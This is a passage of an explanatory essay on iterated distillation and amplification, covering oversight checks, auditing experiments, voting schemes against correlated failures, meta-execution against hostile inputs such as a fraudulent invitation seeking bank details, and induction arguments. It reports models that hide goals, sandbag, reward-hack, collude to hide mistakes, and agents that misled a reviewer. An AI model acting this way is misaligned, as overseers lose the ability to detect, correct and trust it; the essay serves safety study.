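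penalty = P(situation arises in use) × P(model behaves unacceptably, given the situation).

If one request in 10,000 is a certain type of fraudulent invitation, and the team thinks the model would obey half of these, the penalty is 0.00005, or about 50 bad acts per million requests.

Christiano also gives a reason why the team might be able to predict such behaviour without seeing the trigger. Doing serious harm on purpose takes skill, and training develops skill only in the parts of the network that it uses. So the parts that would produce skilful harm must also be active on ordinary training examples, where the team can study them. The argument doesn't apply to clumsy mistakes, which need no skill.

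### Inspecting a model after training or during it

Hubinger describes two ways to build such checks into the loop. In intermittent oversight, the team inspects each new version of the model before it takes over as H's helper, using transparency tools and adversarial attacks to look for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. If the team finds any, it can fix the problem or try a different approach.

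Relaxed adversarial training includes the check in training by training the model both to match the team's answers and to reduce the team's estimate of the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe. This could keep a model from ever becoming deceptive, whereas intermittent oversight may have to catch a model that is already deceptive and has had time to obscure its reasoning.

But training a model to pass a check can teach it to pass without being safe. Its inner workings could become harder to read because training favoured whatever satisfied the team. Distillation by reward adds to this risk because it already gives the model an incentive to fool H. But Hubinger notes that this kind of distillation might also produce helpers that give H more useful information, which would make the team a better overseer.

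Intermittent oversight can also have this problem. If a developer discards every model that fails a check and trains another, the process selects for models that pass the check. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains 20 unsafe models with independent chances of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Christiano warns that repeatedly removing the failures people can understand may leave only those they can't. He thinks a developer should treat a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the whole project, unless it has great confidence in its tools.

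Hubinger suggests making the check easier by looking for a simpler property that rules out deception, and he proposes myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the tree of humans in HCH would say, and not by the answer's consequences. The team would then only have to notice when a model started choosing answers for their consequences, ideally before it had any incentive to hide this.

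Saved versions of the model can help too. Suppose the developer has kept 64 successive versions and the latest one is deceptive. A team using an older, trusted model can inspect the version halfway through, then keep halving the remaining range. Six inspections are enough to find the first deceptive version, and training can restart from the version before it. This works only if the fault persists once it appears and the team can still recognise it in the latest model.

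### When the checkers carry the same error

The main objection to these tools is that H can't do most of the checking, so copies of the model answer the small questions, search for bad inputs and read through the internals. If the model has an alignment error, the copies have it too, unless H instead uses an older model that doesn't. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

Random lapses are the easiest to handle because copies that share a tendency to lapse still do so at different times. If one copy invents a confirmation one time in 1,000, and a second copy independently overlooks such an invention one time in 1,000, an invented confirmation goes unnoticed one time in a million.

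If distillation loses a fine point of judgement, every copy lacks it, so a second copy won't object when the first cancels the payment to the client's brother. But the copies still have the information, so they can list all payments to private individuals if H asks, and H can then decide what to do about the brother. H has to think of the question, though. If one budget in 500 includes such a payment, H has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one in a random sample of 100 budgets.

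An unfamiliar input can also affect the checker. If H asks a second copy whether a strange invitation is safe, that copy has to read the invitation and may follow its instructions. An older model may do no better, because it never saw such an invitation in training either. H can divide the message so that no copy sees all of it, but it is better to find the weakness before a real invitation arrives.

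A different aim is the hardest error to correct. Suppose every copy aims to give H nothing to object to. If one copy hides a mistake, the copy checking its work has the same reason not to report it, so they can cover for each other without communicating. H then has to rely on facts that don't come from a copy, on transparency tools that the copies don't control, or on an older model. The older model may be too weak to judge the new one, and it may already have had the same aim and passed it on through data that looked harmless.

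In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when a flawed model produces its own training data. They used 108 models that had each learned one of four faults, including agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy) and cheating on tasks to get a high score (reward hacking). In five of the seven methods they compared, the flawed model answered new questions and was then trained on those answers, sometimes after a selection step. In one of these methods, self-refinement, the model wrote a draft, reviewed it and produced an improved version. This is much like the repair step in IDA without H.

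The results depended on the fault. Self-refinement reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from bad training on a narrow task, in about three-quarters. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, with improvements in 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani think the results differed because training a model to agree with itself tends to remove brittle faults, which appear in only some of its answers, and strengthen coherent ones.

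They also prove that if answers with higher scores are more likely to be misaligned, choosing the highest-scoring answer makes misalignment more common, and having more answers to choose from never reduces the effect. Suppose 30% of an assistant's drafts flatter the client, and a copy of the assistant picks the best of three drafts. If the copy always prefers flattery, the share of flattering answers rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If it always prefers a draft without flattery, the share falls to 0.3³, or about 3%.

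In the experiments, though, training on the model's own answers without selecting among them explained much of the reduction in brittle faults. Selection wasn't the main reason for the improvements, and together with refinement it contributed to the increase in sycophancy. Since no human took part, we can infer little from the results about how much H could correct. But they suggest that H's judgement matters most for coherent faults, which the copies won't fix by themselves.

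### Finding behaviour that researchers have hidden

Auditing experiments test whether an overseer can find a fault without knowing what to look for. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then ask an auditor to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests with teams of people. In the first, by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective to exploit its reward. In the other, talking to the models wasn't enough for the auditors to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

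AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so the test can be repeated many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Another hid messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believed it was generating training data. The second behaviour would be especially dangerous in IDA, where a model's output helps train its successor.

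The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

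| Tool available, besides ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of simulated conversations designed to expose bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many automatically chosen openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many automatically chosen prompts for which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
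| Many automatically chosen texts for the model to continue outside a chat | 58.0% |

The best tools used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Without this help, the auditor had little success with the same techniques. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could have asked the model to continue a text, it never did. An amplified team could easily have many copies try different prompts, and these results suggest that doing so helps.

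Tools for looking inside the model helped less. With the easiest models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models that had received the more effective training against confession, the tools lowered the rate slightly.

Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, a tool showed internal features related to competitive programming problems. The auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and didn't test whether the model was faking its solutions. In IDA, H's team would also have to think of the right question before its many copies could answer it.

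Training the models not to confess also illustrates the risk of training a model on the overseer's check. The models admitted to their behaviour much less often after this training, but still showed it more strongly than the original Llama. In the group that was hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These figures may be too pessimistic for IDA, because the auditor was a small model with a limited budget and an amplified team should be much more capable. But the auditor wasn't a copy of the model it investigated, so it had no shared fault to cover up. The audited models had narrow, deliberately planted behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely. Their method measures only detection, and an overseer who finds a fault still has to correct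 it.

### Correcting failures that people can already measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could correct known faults in other models. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly did the following:

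1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents.
2. Propose a method and write a short paper describing it, before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejected it if it used test data or text from a stronger model.
4. Train a small open model for about 30 minutes.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, and share the score with the other agents.

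Each of three to five tests measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. The evaluator combined these shares into a score using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average is 40%. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly weakened the model's general abilities.

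For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and usually reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Improving the score on only one test didn't produce results that generalised, so correcting a fault seems to require several ways of measuring it.

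About three-quarters of the methods used text that the faulty model had written itself. For sycophancy, almost all of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Africa and Mani, by contrast, found that training on a flawed model's own answers usually made sycophancy worse. The methods here chose answers to target a specific fault, and outside tests showed whether that fault had become less common. A faulty model's own text can therefore be used to correct it if something other than the model decides which parts are good.

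The agents also seemed to benefit from working together. In a test on sycophancy, they closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each condition had one run, so this is only suggestive.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead reflects luck in the scoring.

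In another experiment, a slightly weaker model corrected a stronger one, the reverse of IDA's usual order. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5's data had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So an overseer may not always need to be stronger than the model it corrects, at least when it has a reliable measure of the fault.

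A monitor that read the records of all 1,601 attempts confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but an overseer made of copies with a different aim might be.

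The success also depends on people having already found and measured each fault. If a fault is rare or unknown, the agents have no test to improve on. Chen and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict such faults from the faults of earlier models. They didn't test whether the corrections would last through extensive further reinforcement learning, which the next round of IDA might include.

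## How amplification can add failures of its own

Amplification can repair errors, as the previous section discussed, but it can also introduce them. An amplified team consists mostly of calls to a fallible model, and combining many calls can produce failures that no single copy would produce alone.

### When no part understands the whole

Yudkowsky argued against Christiano that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks such a room could understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. But the person then has no influence over what the room says, so if the room orders dinner, the order won't reflect the person's taste in food.

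He thinks goodness gets lost in the same way, because an agent's alignment extends only to what the agent understands. Suppose a developer trains kind and honest people to operate the parts of a computer, and even lets them write a different symbol whenever they think that's right. They still can't steer the computer towards good ends, because they don't know what the symbols are for.

Christiano described the fully unrolled team as people who each work for one day and pass messages along, none of whom sees the whole task. Yudkowsky asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced way of training neural networks, if each member starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn no more than algebra by evening. He suspects they could do it only by following a program that none of them understands. None of them could then tell whether the team was using the invention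 for good or ill.

Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures within a system, and that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out misaligned optimisation, and that the scheme fails if they do. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into safe pieces, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

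The problem can appear in ordinary tasks. Suppose a team wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, given that subgoal without being told its purpose, achieves it by counting every view three times. Each group was trying to help, but the team has optimised for something its overseer doesn't want.

Christiano gives a subtler case in *Universality and security amplification*. H asks one copy what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. H then asks another copy which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the team is now optimising for a written description and has stopped checking with the user. Christiano concludes that H needs more than common sense and has to know which kinds of optimisation make a team incorrigible. He considers this an important unsolved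 problem. He also worries that some ideas might spread through a large team because they are good at spreading, and that these could come to pursue ends of their own.

Aligned parts don't always make an aligned whole, so Yudkowsky asked what narrower assumption the scheme relies on. Christiano's later essay *Towards formalizing universality* proposes ascription universality as a candidate. A question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano believes that the alignment of IDA largely depends on whether HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting one another, has this property. No single person would then have to understand Hessian-free optimisation, as long as the team could answer any question about what the method was doing and why.

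### Experiments with teams of aligned models

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of copies of the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US regulators had penalised companies, so each could be done in a profitable but harmful way. In the other two tasks, a manager and several programmers built software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

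With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published standards of behaviour less closely. Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

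The transcripts support Yudkowsky's objection. The manager split the task into narrower ones, and whatever it left out of a subtask's description tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those that only had to search the web or forecast revenue did their part without considering them. Most single agents built news recommenders with hard-coded safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but most teams built theirs without any.

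Extra reviewers didn't solve the problem. In the consultancy, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without comment.

A better-aligned model reduced the problem on some tasks. The table shows how far the average team's ethics score fell below a single agent's, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

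| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, but the gap between the single model and the worse-behaved team stayed the same. Shen and colleagues also found a gap with Claude Sonnet 4, but little or none with two GPT models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even alone. So teams don't always behave worse than their members, but testing the members individually doesn't show how the team will behave.

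These teams had no human member. In IDA, H can put the ethical constraint into each subquestion and check the final answer against it. But each copy that receives a subquestion was trained to imitate an earlier team, so its answer reflects how that team divided the work. If that team dropped a constraint, distillation would train the next model to answer without applying it, and H would see only the answers.

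### One bad answer among ten

Even if the team divides its work well, a single copy may fail at random. Suppose H consults ten copies, each of which fails 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the result. The team then fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If distillation produces a model that fails as often as this team, and H consults ten copies of the new model, the failure rate rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rate rises because the team depends on more members, not because the members became worse in either round.

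The assumption that any failure spoils the result is too strict for ordinary mistakes, since H can often still produce a good plan after one bad restaurant recommendation. But Christiano has in mind a copy that stops cooperating and gives whatever answer does the most harm. One such answer about who has access to the client's bank account could ruin an otherwise sound plan.

He calls the remedy reliability amplification, which means combining copies of a model so that the combination fails less often than one copy. His proposal for a single decision works like this:

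1. Three copies discuss the question for a while.
2. Each copy proposes an action.
3. Each copy says which of the three proposals it approves of.
4. The system chooses at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. Two or more of the three are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 0.03% when ε is 1%, and in that case the vote can't help. Exactly one is bad with probability close to 3ε. If the system then picked one of the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about ε. The benefit of voting therefore depends on whether the two good copies can recognise a good proposal. If they always can, the failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε².

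This best case can be combined with the earlier example. In each round, a three-way vote replaces each of H's ten calls, so H uses thirty copies. If a vote fails with probability v = 3ε² − 2ε³, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − v)¹⁰.

The table follows three models with different initial failure rates.

| | Starts at 1% | Starts at 3% | Starts at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 0.30% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
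| After 2 rounds | 0.027% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| After 3 rounds | 0.0002% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| After 4 rounds | Below 0.0001% | 0.41% | 23% |
| After 5 rounds | Below 0.0001% | 0.05% | 77% |

When the failure rate is below about 3.5%, the vote removes more failures than the ten calls add, and the rate falls faster with each round. Above that, the calls add more failures than the vote removes, and the rate rises. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that copies fail independently, that good copies always recognise a good proposal, and that distillation adds no failures of its own.

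Suppose we relax the second assumption, so that a lone bad copy gets its proposal through 10% of the time. For small ε, the vote then reduces the failure rate only to about 0.3ε, and the ten calls raise it to about 3ε. The failure rate therefore roughly triples in each round, however low it was at the start. One solution is to hold a vote among three groups of three. If the groups are as good at recognising bad proposals as single copies are, this reduces the rate to about 0.09ε, and ten such calls bring it to 0.9ε. The loop is stable again, but H now needs ninety copies instead of the ten it would need without voting.

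Votes also cost ability, because copies that spend their time arguing and criticising have less time to think about the question. Christiano states the resulting condition as

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Here, consulting helpers adds Δ′ of ability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a vote lowers ability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. The condition is that consulting helpers must add more ability per unit of reliability lost than voting removes per unit of reliability restored. Suppose consulting helpers adds 10 points of ability and multiplies failures by 10, and a vote divides failures by 3.3. Returning to the original failure rate then takes about 1.9 votes on average. If each vote lowers ability by 4 points, the round gains a little over 2 points overall. If each vote lowers it by 6, the round loses about 1.5 points, and a model kept reliable this way gets weaker each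 time the loop repeats. Christiano considered the condition quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

Distillation by reward gives some protection against random grading errors. If the team grades actions from 0 to 1 and gives a wrong grade at random 1% of the time, an action's average grade changes by at most 0.01. A terrible action still earns a low grade on average, so the model learns to avoid it. This doesn't help if the team always overrates the same terrible action.

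### What the vote takes for granted

An ordinary computer can run a calculation three times and take the majority answer, because every working run will reach the one correct result. But H's questions often have many good answers. Christiano imagines a model that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies of the model with good answers can't agree on one of them, and nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

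Voting works very well where each step has one right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes over a million moves. The system sampled at least three answers for each move, kept sampling until one answer had enough support, and finished without an error. A few moves took notably more votes than the rest, which the paper mentions as a possible concern. Perhaps the sampled answers for those moves tended to share the same mistake.

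A longer task without a fixed solution is harder. Suppose three copies plan a conference. One wants a cheap hotel to leave more money for speakers, another wants a grand hotel to attract sponsors, and the third wants to hold the event online. Each first move makes sense only as part of its own plan. Once the vote has chosen the cheap hotel, only one copy knows what to do next, and if that copy fails, the others can't take over. Christiano says the copies must agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

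His scheme also needs the copies to have similar abilities. If one is malicious and far cleverer than the other two, it may persuade them to accept its proposal. Even if they reject it, the malicious copy can swing the vote towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to see. Copies of one distilled model meet the similarity condition about as well as anything could, because they have the same weights. But the shared weights also make them likely to fail on the same questions.

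*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula that shows what happens then. Let P be the chance that a copy fails on a particular question, which may vary from question to question. When three copies vote on a yes-or-no question, the average failure rate of the majority is

E[3P² − 2P³],

where E is the average over questions. If P is 1% for every question, this is about 0.03%. If every copy always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest, it is 1%, exactly the rate for a single copy.

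The gains in the table above disappear if even a small share of failures are common to all copies. Suppose copies fail 1% of the time, and half of these failures are on questions that every copy gets wrong. The vote removes nearly all the random failures but none of the common ones, which leaves a failure rate of about 0.51%. Over ten such calls on different questions, the failure rate rises to about 5%, compared with 0.3% if all failures were independent. At this 1% starting rate, the round reduces the failure rate only if fewer than about 7.5% of failures are common to all copies.

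The evidence suggests that current models often exceed that. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote, and ran each prediction five times. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama for 84% to 90%. The error rate for the worst-predicted group was statistically the same with five runs as with one. Researchers sometimes express this as an effective number of votes,

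N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of copies and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent ones. However many copies vote, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, or 3.3 in this case. That paper, which concerns competition mathematics, also tried giving the voters different reasoning strategies so that they would make different mistakes, and this didn't work.

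*Odds Law* (2026) proves that when voters share causes of error, the majority's failure rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right as the number of voters grows. If shared causes make the copies less accurate but still right more than half the time, enough votes can correct their errors.

H could consult models from different developers, although IDA doesn't provide for this. The benefit would be limited because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Different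 models also differ in ability, so H would give up some of the balance that Christiano's scheme requires.

Voting still corrects errors that differ from one sample to the next. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a result in which a majority vote among samples from one model raised its score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Christiano's three copies also argue before they vote, so a copy that has noticed a mistake can explain it to the others. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers.

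Discussion has risks too, since agents can adopt a view just because others hold it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina et al., 2026) simulated how opinions spread among AI agents and found that conformity can push a population of individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between language models can magnify their biases, create new ones or overturn their individual preferences, and that these effects don't grow steadily with group size. H therefore can't assume that a discussion that works with three copies will work with thirty.

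### Inputs that mislead every copy

Christiano's definition of reliability amplification excludes failures that the copies share. It assumes that each copy has probability 1 − ε of behaving well on every possible input. He illustrates this with copies of himself. If each copy felt an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed one day in a million, a large group would rarely contain two such copies at the same time, and the rest could outvote the one. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

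He calls such an input an attack, and he uses "security amplification" to mean making attacks harder to find. He measures security by how hard it is to find an attack, because an adversary, possibly another AI, may be looking for an input that would almost never occur by chance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warned that alignment methods that rely on helper models will fail if the main model exploits the helpers. It rated the main model's ability to do this as high under the imitation version of IDA.

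His proposed method is meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. The system stores the input as a tree of short messages. Each message contains a little text and pointers to other messages, and a copy that reads it sees the text but not the messages it points to. The copy can follow a pointer, start a new copy, ask another copy a question or send back an answer.

Suppose the assistant receives the strange calendar invitation with a note asking for the client's bank details. The first copy sees only the question "What should the assistant do about [invitation]?", where the brackets mark a pointer. It asks a second copy who sent the invitation and a third what the note requests. The third copy passes parts of the note to other copies and learns from their answers that the note asks for bank details. The first copy then decides what to do without having read the note. A copy that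 reads part of the note may still be fooled by it, but it can only send back a bad answer.

Christiano's test case is a model that fails whenever the words "not playing solitaire" appear in its input or its reasoning, a flaw nobody knows about. In meta-execution, each word goes to a different copy of the model, and other copies work out how the words fit together without seeing them side by side. A copy might still write the phrase in a question of its own, but copies can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force a particular unusual phrase. If the phrase occasionally appears by chance, the failure is random and voting can handle it. The method can't protect a model that fails on a phrase as common as "one more".

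The same approach might help with an argument that is more persuasive than it should be. Copies would judge abstract steps, such as whether one claim follows from two others, and none would read the whole argument. The team would accept the conclusion only if it still looked sound when judged this way. Christiano admits that some bad argument might remain convincing at every level of abstraction, though he struggles to think of an example.

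In *Universality and security amplification*, he sketches why dividing questions should make a team safer. He imagines a person inventing questions at random, and defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability of inventing Q. Half the time, the person invents a question indirectly, by thinking of a larger question and picking one of its parts. A part that could belong to many larger questions is therefore likely to come up, which gives it a low complexity. "Did this guest reply?" could be part of planning a dinner, a wedding or a conference. If each larger question has N parts, a part is simpler than the original as long as nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1/(2N). For 16 parts, this means that each part must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

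If every question above some basic level splits into simpler ones, and the simplest attack on one copy is above that level, then the team can divide any attack until all the pieces are harmless. An attack on the team must be more complex than an attack on one copy, and another round of amplification increases the required complexity again. Developers could test the starting point by inventing questions and looking for any that mislead a careful person. Christiano estimates that ten people could produce about two million questions a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He says that his definition of complexity can't be the right one.

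Some skills work only on the whole input, so dividing everything into small pieces damages them. Wei Dai gives the example of translation. A translator who has learned French from thousands of sentences can't explain each choice as a series of small steps. If no copy is allowed to read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the team may know no French and only recommend consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss as long as the team can still work out most things by reasoning and learn to use outside sources, including human experts, though he doesn't claim to know that it can.

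Meta-execution also makes Yudkowsky's objection harder to answer. Showing each copy less makes it harder to attack, but also limits what it can know about what the team is doing. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, the agents with narrow tasks were the ones that overlooked the ethical problem. A team that divided a question finely enough to neutralise a fraudulent note might also divide it too finely for any copy to notice that the plan would harm someone. Meta-execution would then depend entirely on the team being able to answer questions that none of its members could.

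In a note he later added to his original proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution couldn't work on its own. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses the model inherited from H. Distillation adds more weaknesses, and he expected developers to need other methods for those, such as informed oversight.

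## What must be passed on from one round to the next

To argue that IDA stays safe for any number of rounds, one must choose a property and show that the first model has it and that each round passes it on to the next model. Cotra's requirements use alignment as this property, so the argument fails at the first distillation that loses any alignment. If later rounds are supposed to repair such losses, every model must also inherit whatever makes a team good at finding and repairing them.

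### Behaving well and judging well

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised this difficulty in a discussion with Christiano. A[n] may behave well only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain plans, so the induction can't simply rely on a well-behaved A[n] to check that A[n+1] is nice too. Suppose A[1] never moves the client's money around to make its own work look better, because it hasn't worked out how. If A[2] has worked it out, A[1]'s clean record gives H no reason to think A[1] would object.

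Christiano confirmed that he meant something stronger. An aligned model in his sense takes no unaligned actions, and it also judges more capable models in a way that preserves alignment, including their ability to judge the models that come after them, and so on. This amounts to a ladder of conditions:

- G₀(A): A takes no unaligned actions.
- Gₖ₊₁(A): G₀(A) holds, and A approves a successor only if the successor has Gₖ.

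An aligned model has Gₖ for every k. If A[0] has this property, and each later model is used only if its predecessor approves it, then every later model used has the property too.

The induction is valid, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition. Somebody still has to show that A[0] would judge every more capable successor correctly, including successors unlike anything its developers have seen. Armstrong finds this much less intuitive than the idea that nice models produce nice models. A commenter under his post argued that H is in effect A[−1] and H's parents are A[−2], so the induction has no valid place to start.

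Armstrong expects any proposed concept of alignment to end in one of four ways:

1. It doesn't carry over from one model to the next.
2. It carries over, but only because it already contains everything people want from a friendly AI, so the induction adds nothing.
3. It carries over and the induction does real work, but the concept is too narrow to make the final model friendly.
4. It carries over, the induction does real work and the result is friendly, but one or two rounds would have been enough.

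He thinks the last is least likely. It would apply if a goal were safe except for a few specific unsolved problems. Developers could then build a few levels of smarter AI, under tight restrictions, just to solve those problems.

Another commenter gave an example of a fault that early checks would miss. An AI is misaligned about how much energy it may use, and its consumption starts at one watt and grows tenfold each round. After ten rounds it uses 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. After nineteen it uses 10 billion gigawatts, more than 50 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The fault is the same in every round, but an overseer who looked only at behaviour would have approved the first several models.

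The four outcomes look hard to avoid if every model maximises a simple utility function (a formula that scores results), but one reply argued that the early models in IDA needn't do this. A model could aim to help people, recognise that it doesn't know how best to do so, and ask. This might continue for many rounds before a model knew enough to pursue a settled goal. The early rounds would then pass on a habit of asking instead of a finished set of values, and the induction would have mattered.

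### Two guarantees

According to Christiano, each model must provide two guarantees. The performance guarantee is that the model does well on average over the tasks it receives. The control guarantee is that it never works against its overseer, whatever the input. The performance guarantee isn't enough, because a model that sabotaged its overseer once in a million requests could do permanent damage and still have an excellent average.

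A participant in the online discussion of the proposal doubted that these guarantees would be enough even if a developer achieved both. In that critic's version, they amount to choosing the model π that maximises

V(π) = E[f(o, π(o))] − maxₒ c(o, π(o)).

Here o is a request, π(o) is the model's response, f measures how good the response is, and c measures how catastrophic it is. The formula scores each response separately, but the value of a response often depends on the others. Suppose two copies of an assistant each book rooms for half of a group, and either of two hotels would be fine. If each copy picks a hotel at random, every booking gets the highest score and nothing catastrophic happens, but the group is split between the hotels half the time. Similarly, one wrong character matters much more in an otherwise correct program than in one that already fails to run.

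Christiano suggested scoring each response by the difference it makes, given everything else the model does. But if a prize requires three right answers and the model has none, getting one right makes no difference, so training has nothing to reward. He would leave such cases to the overseer, who can penalise the first mistake anyway. He also regarded predictability, which the hotel example requires, as a separate skill, like being good at chess. That fits his definition of alignment, since neither copy was trying to split the group.

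A related objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that an AI doing something as big as helping to prevent a war makes many small decisions. A flaw in its picture of the world could push many of them in the same bad direction, even if none looks catastrophic on its own. The critic concluded that avoiding catastrophe is part of all the reasoning in such a task, and that a developer can't treat it as a separate requirement.

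### Whether the team can certify the next model

Dai raised a different objection, about the step from one round to the next. Even if Amplify(A) meets both guarantees, distillation may produce a model that works against its overseer, and the team has to detect this and disapprove of it. The performance guarantee holds only on average, so the team may miss an obscure case, and the control guarantee covers only what the team itself does. Dai therefore thought the induction also needed a guarantee that the team can detect any violation of the control guarantee in the models that IDA will produce, and any loss of this ability. Like the stronger definition that Christiano gave Armstrong, this makes good judgement part of what each round has to pass on.

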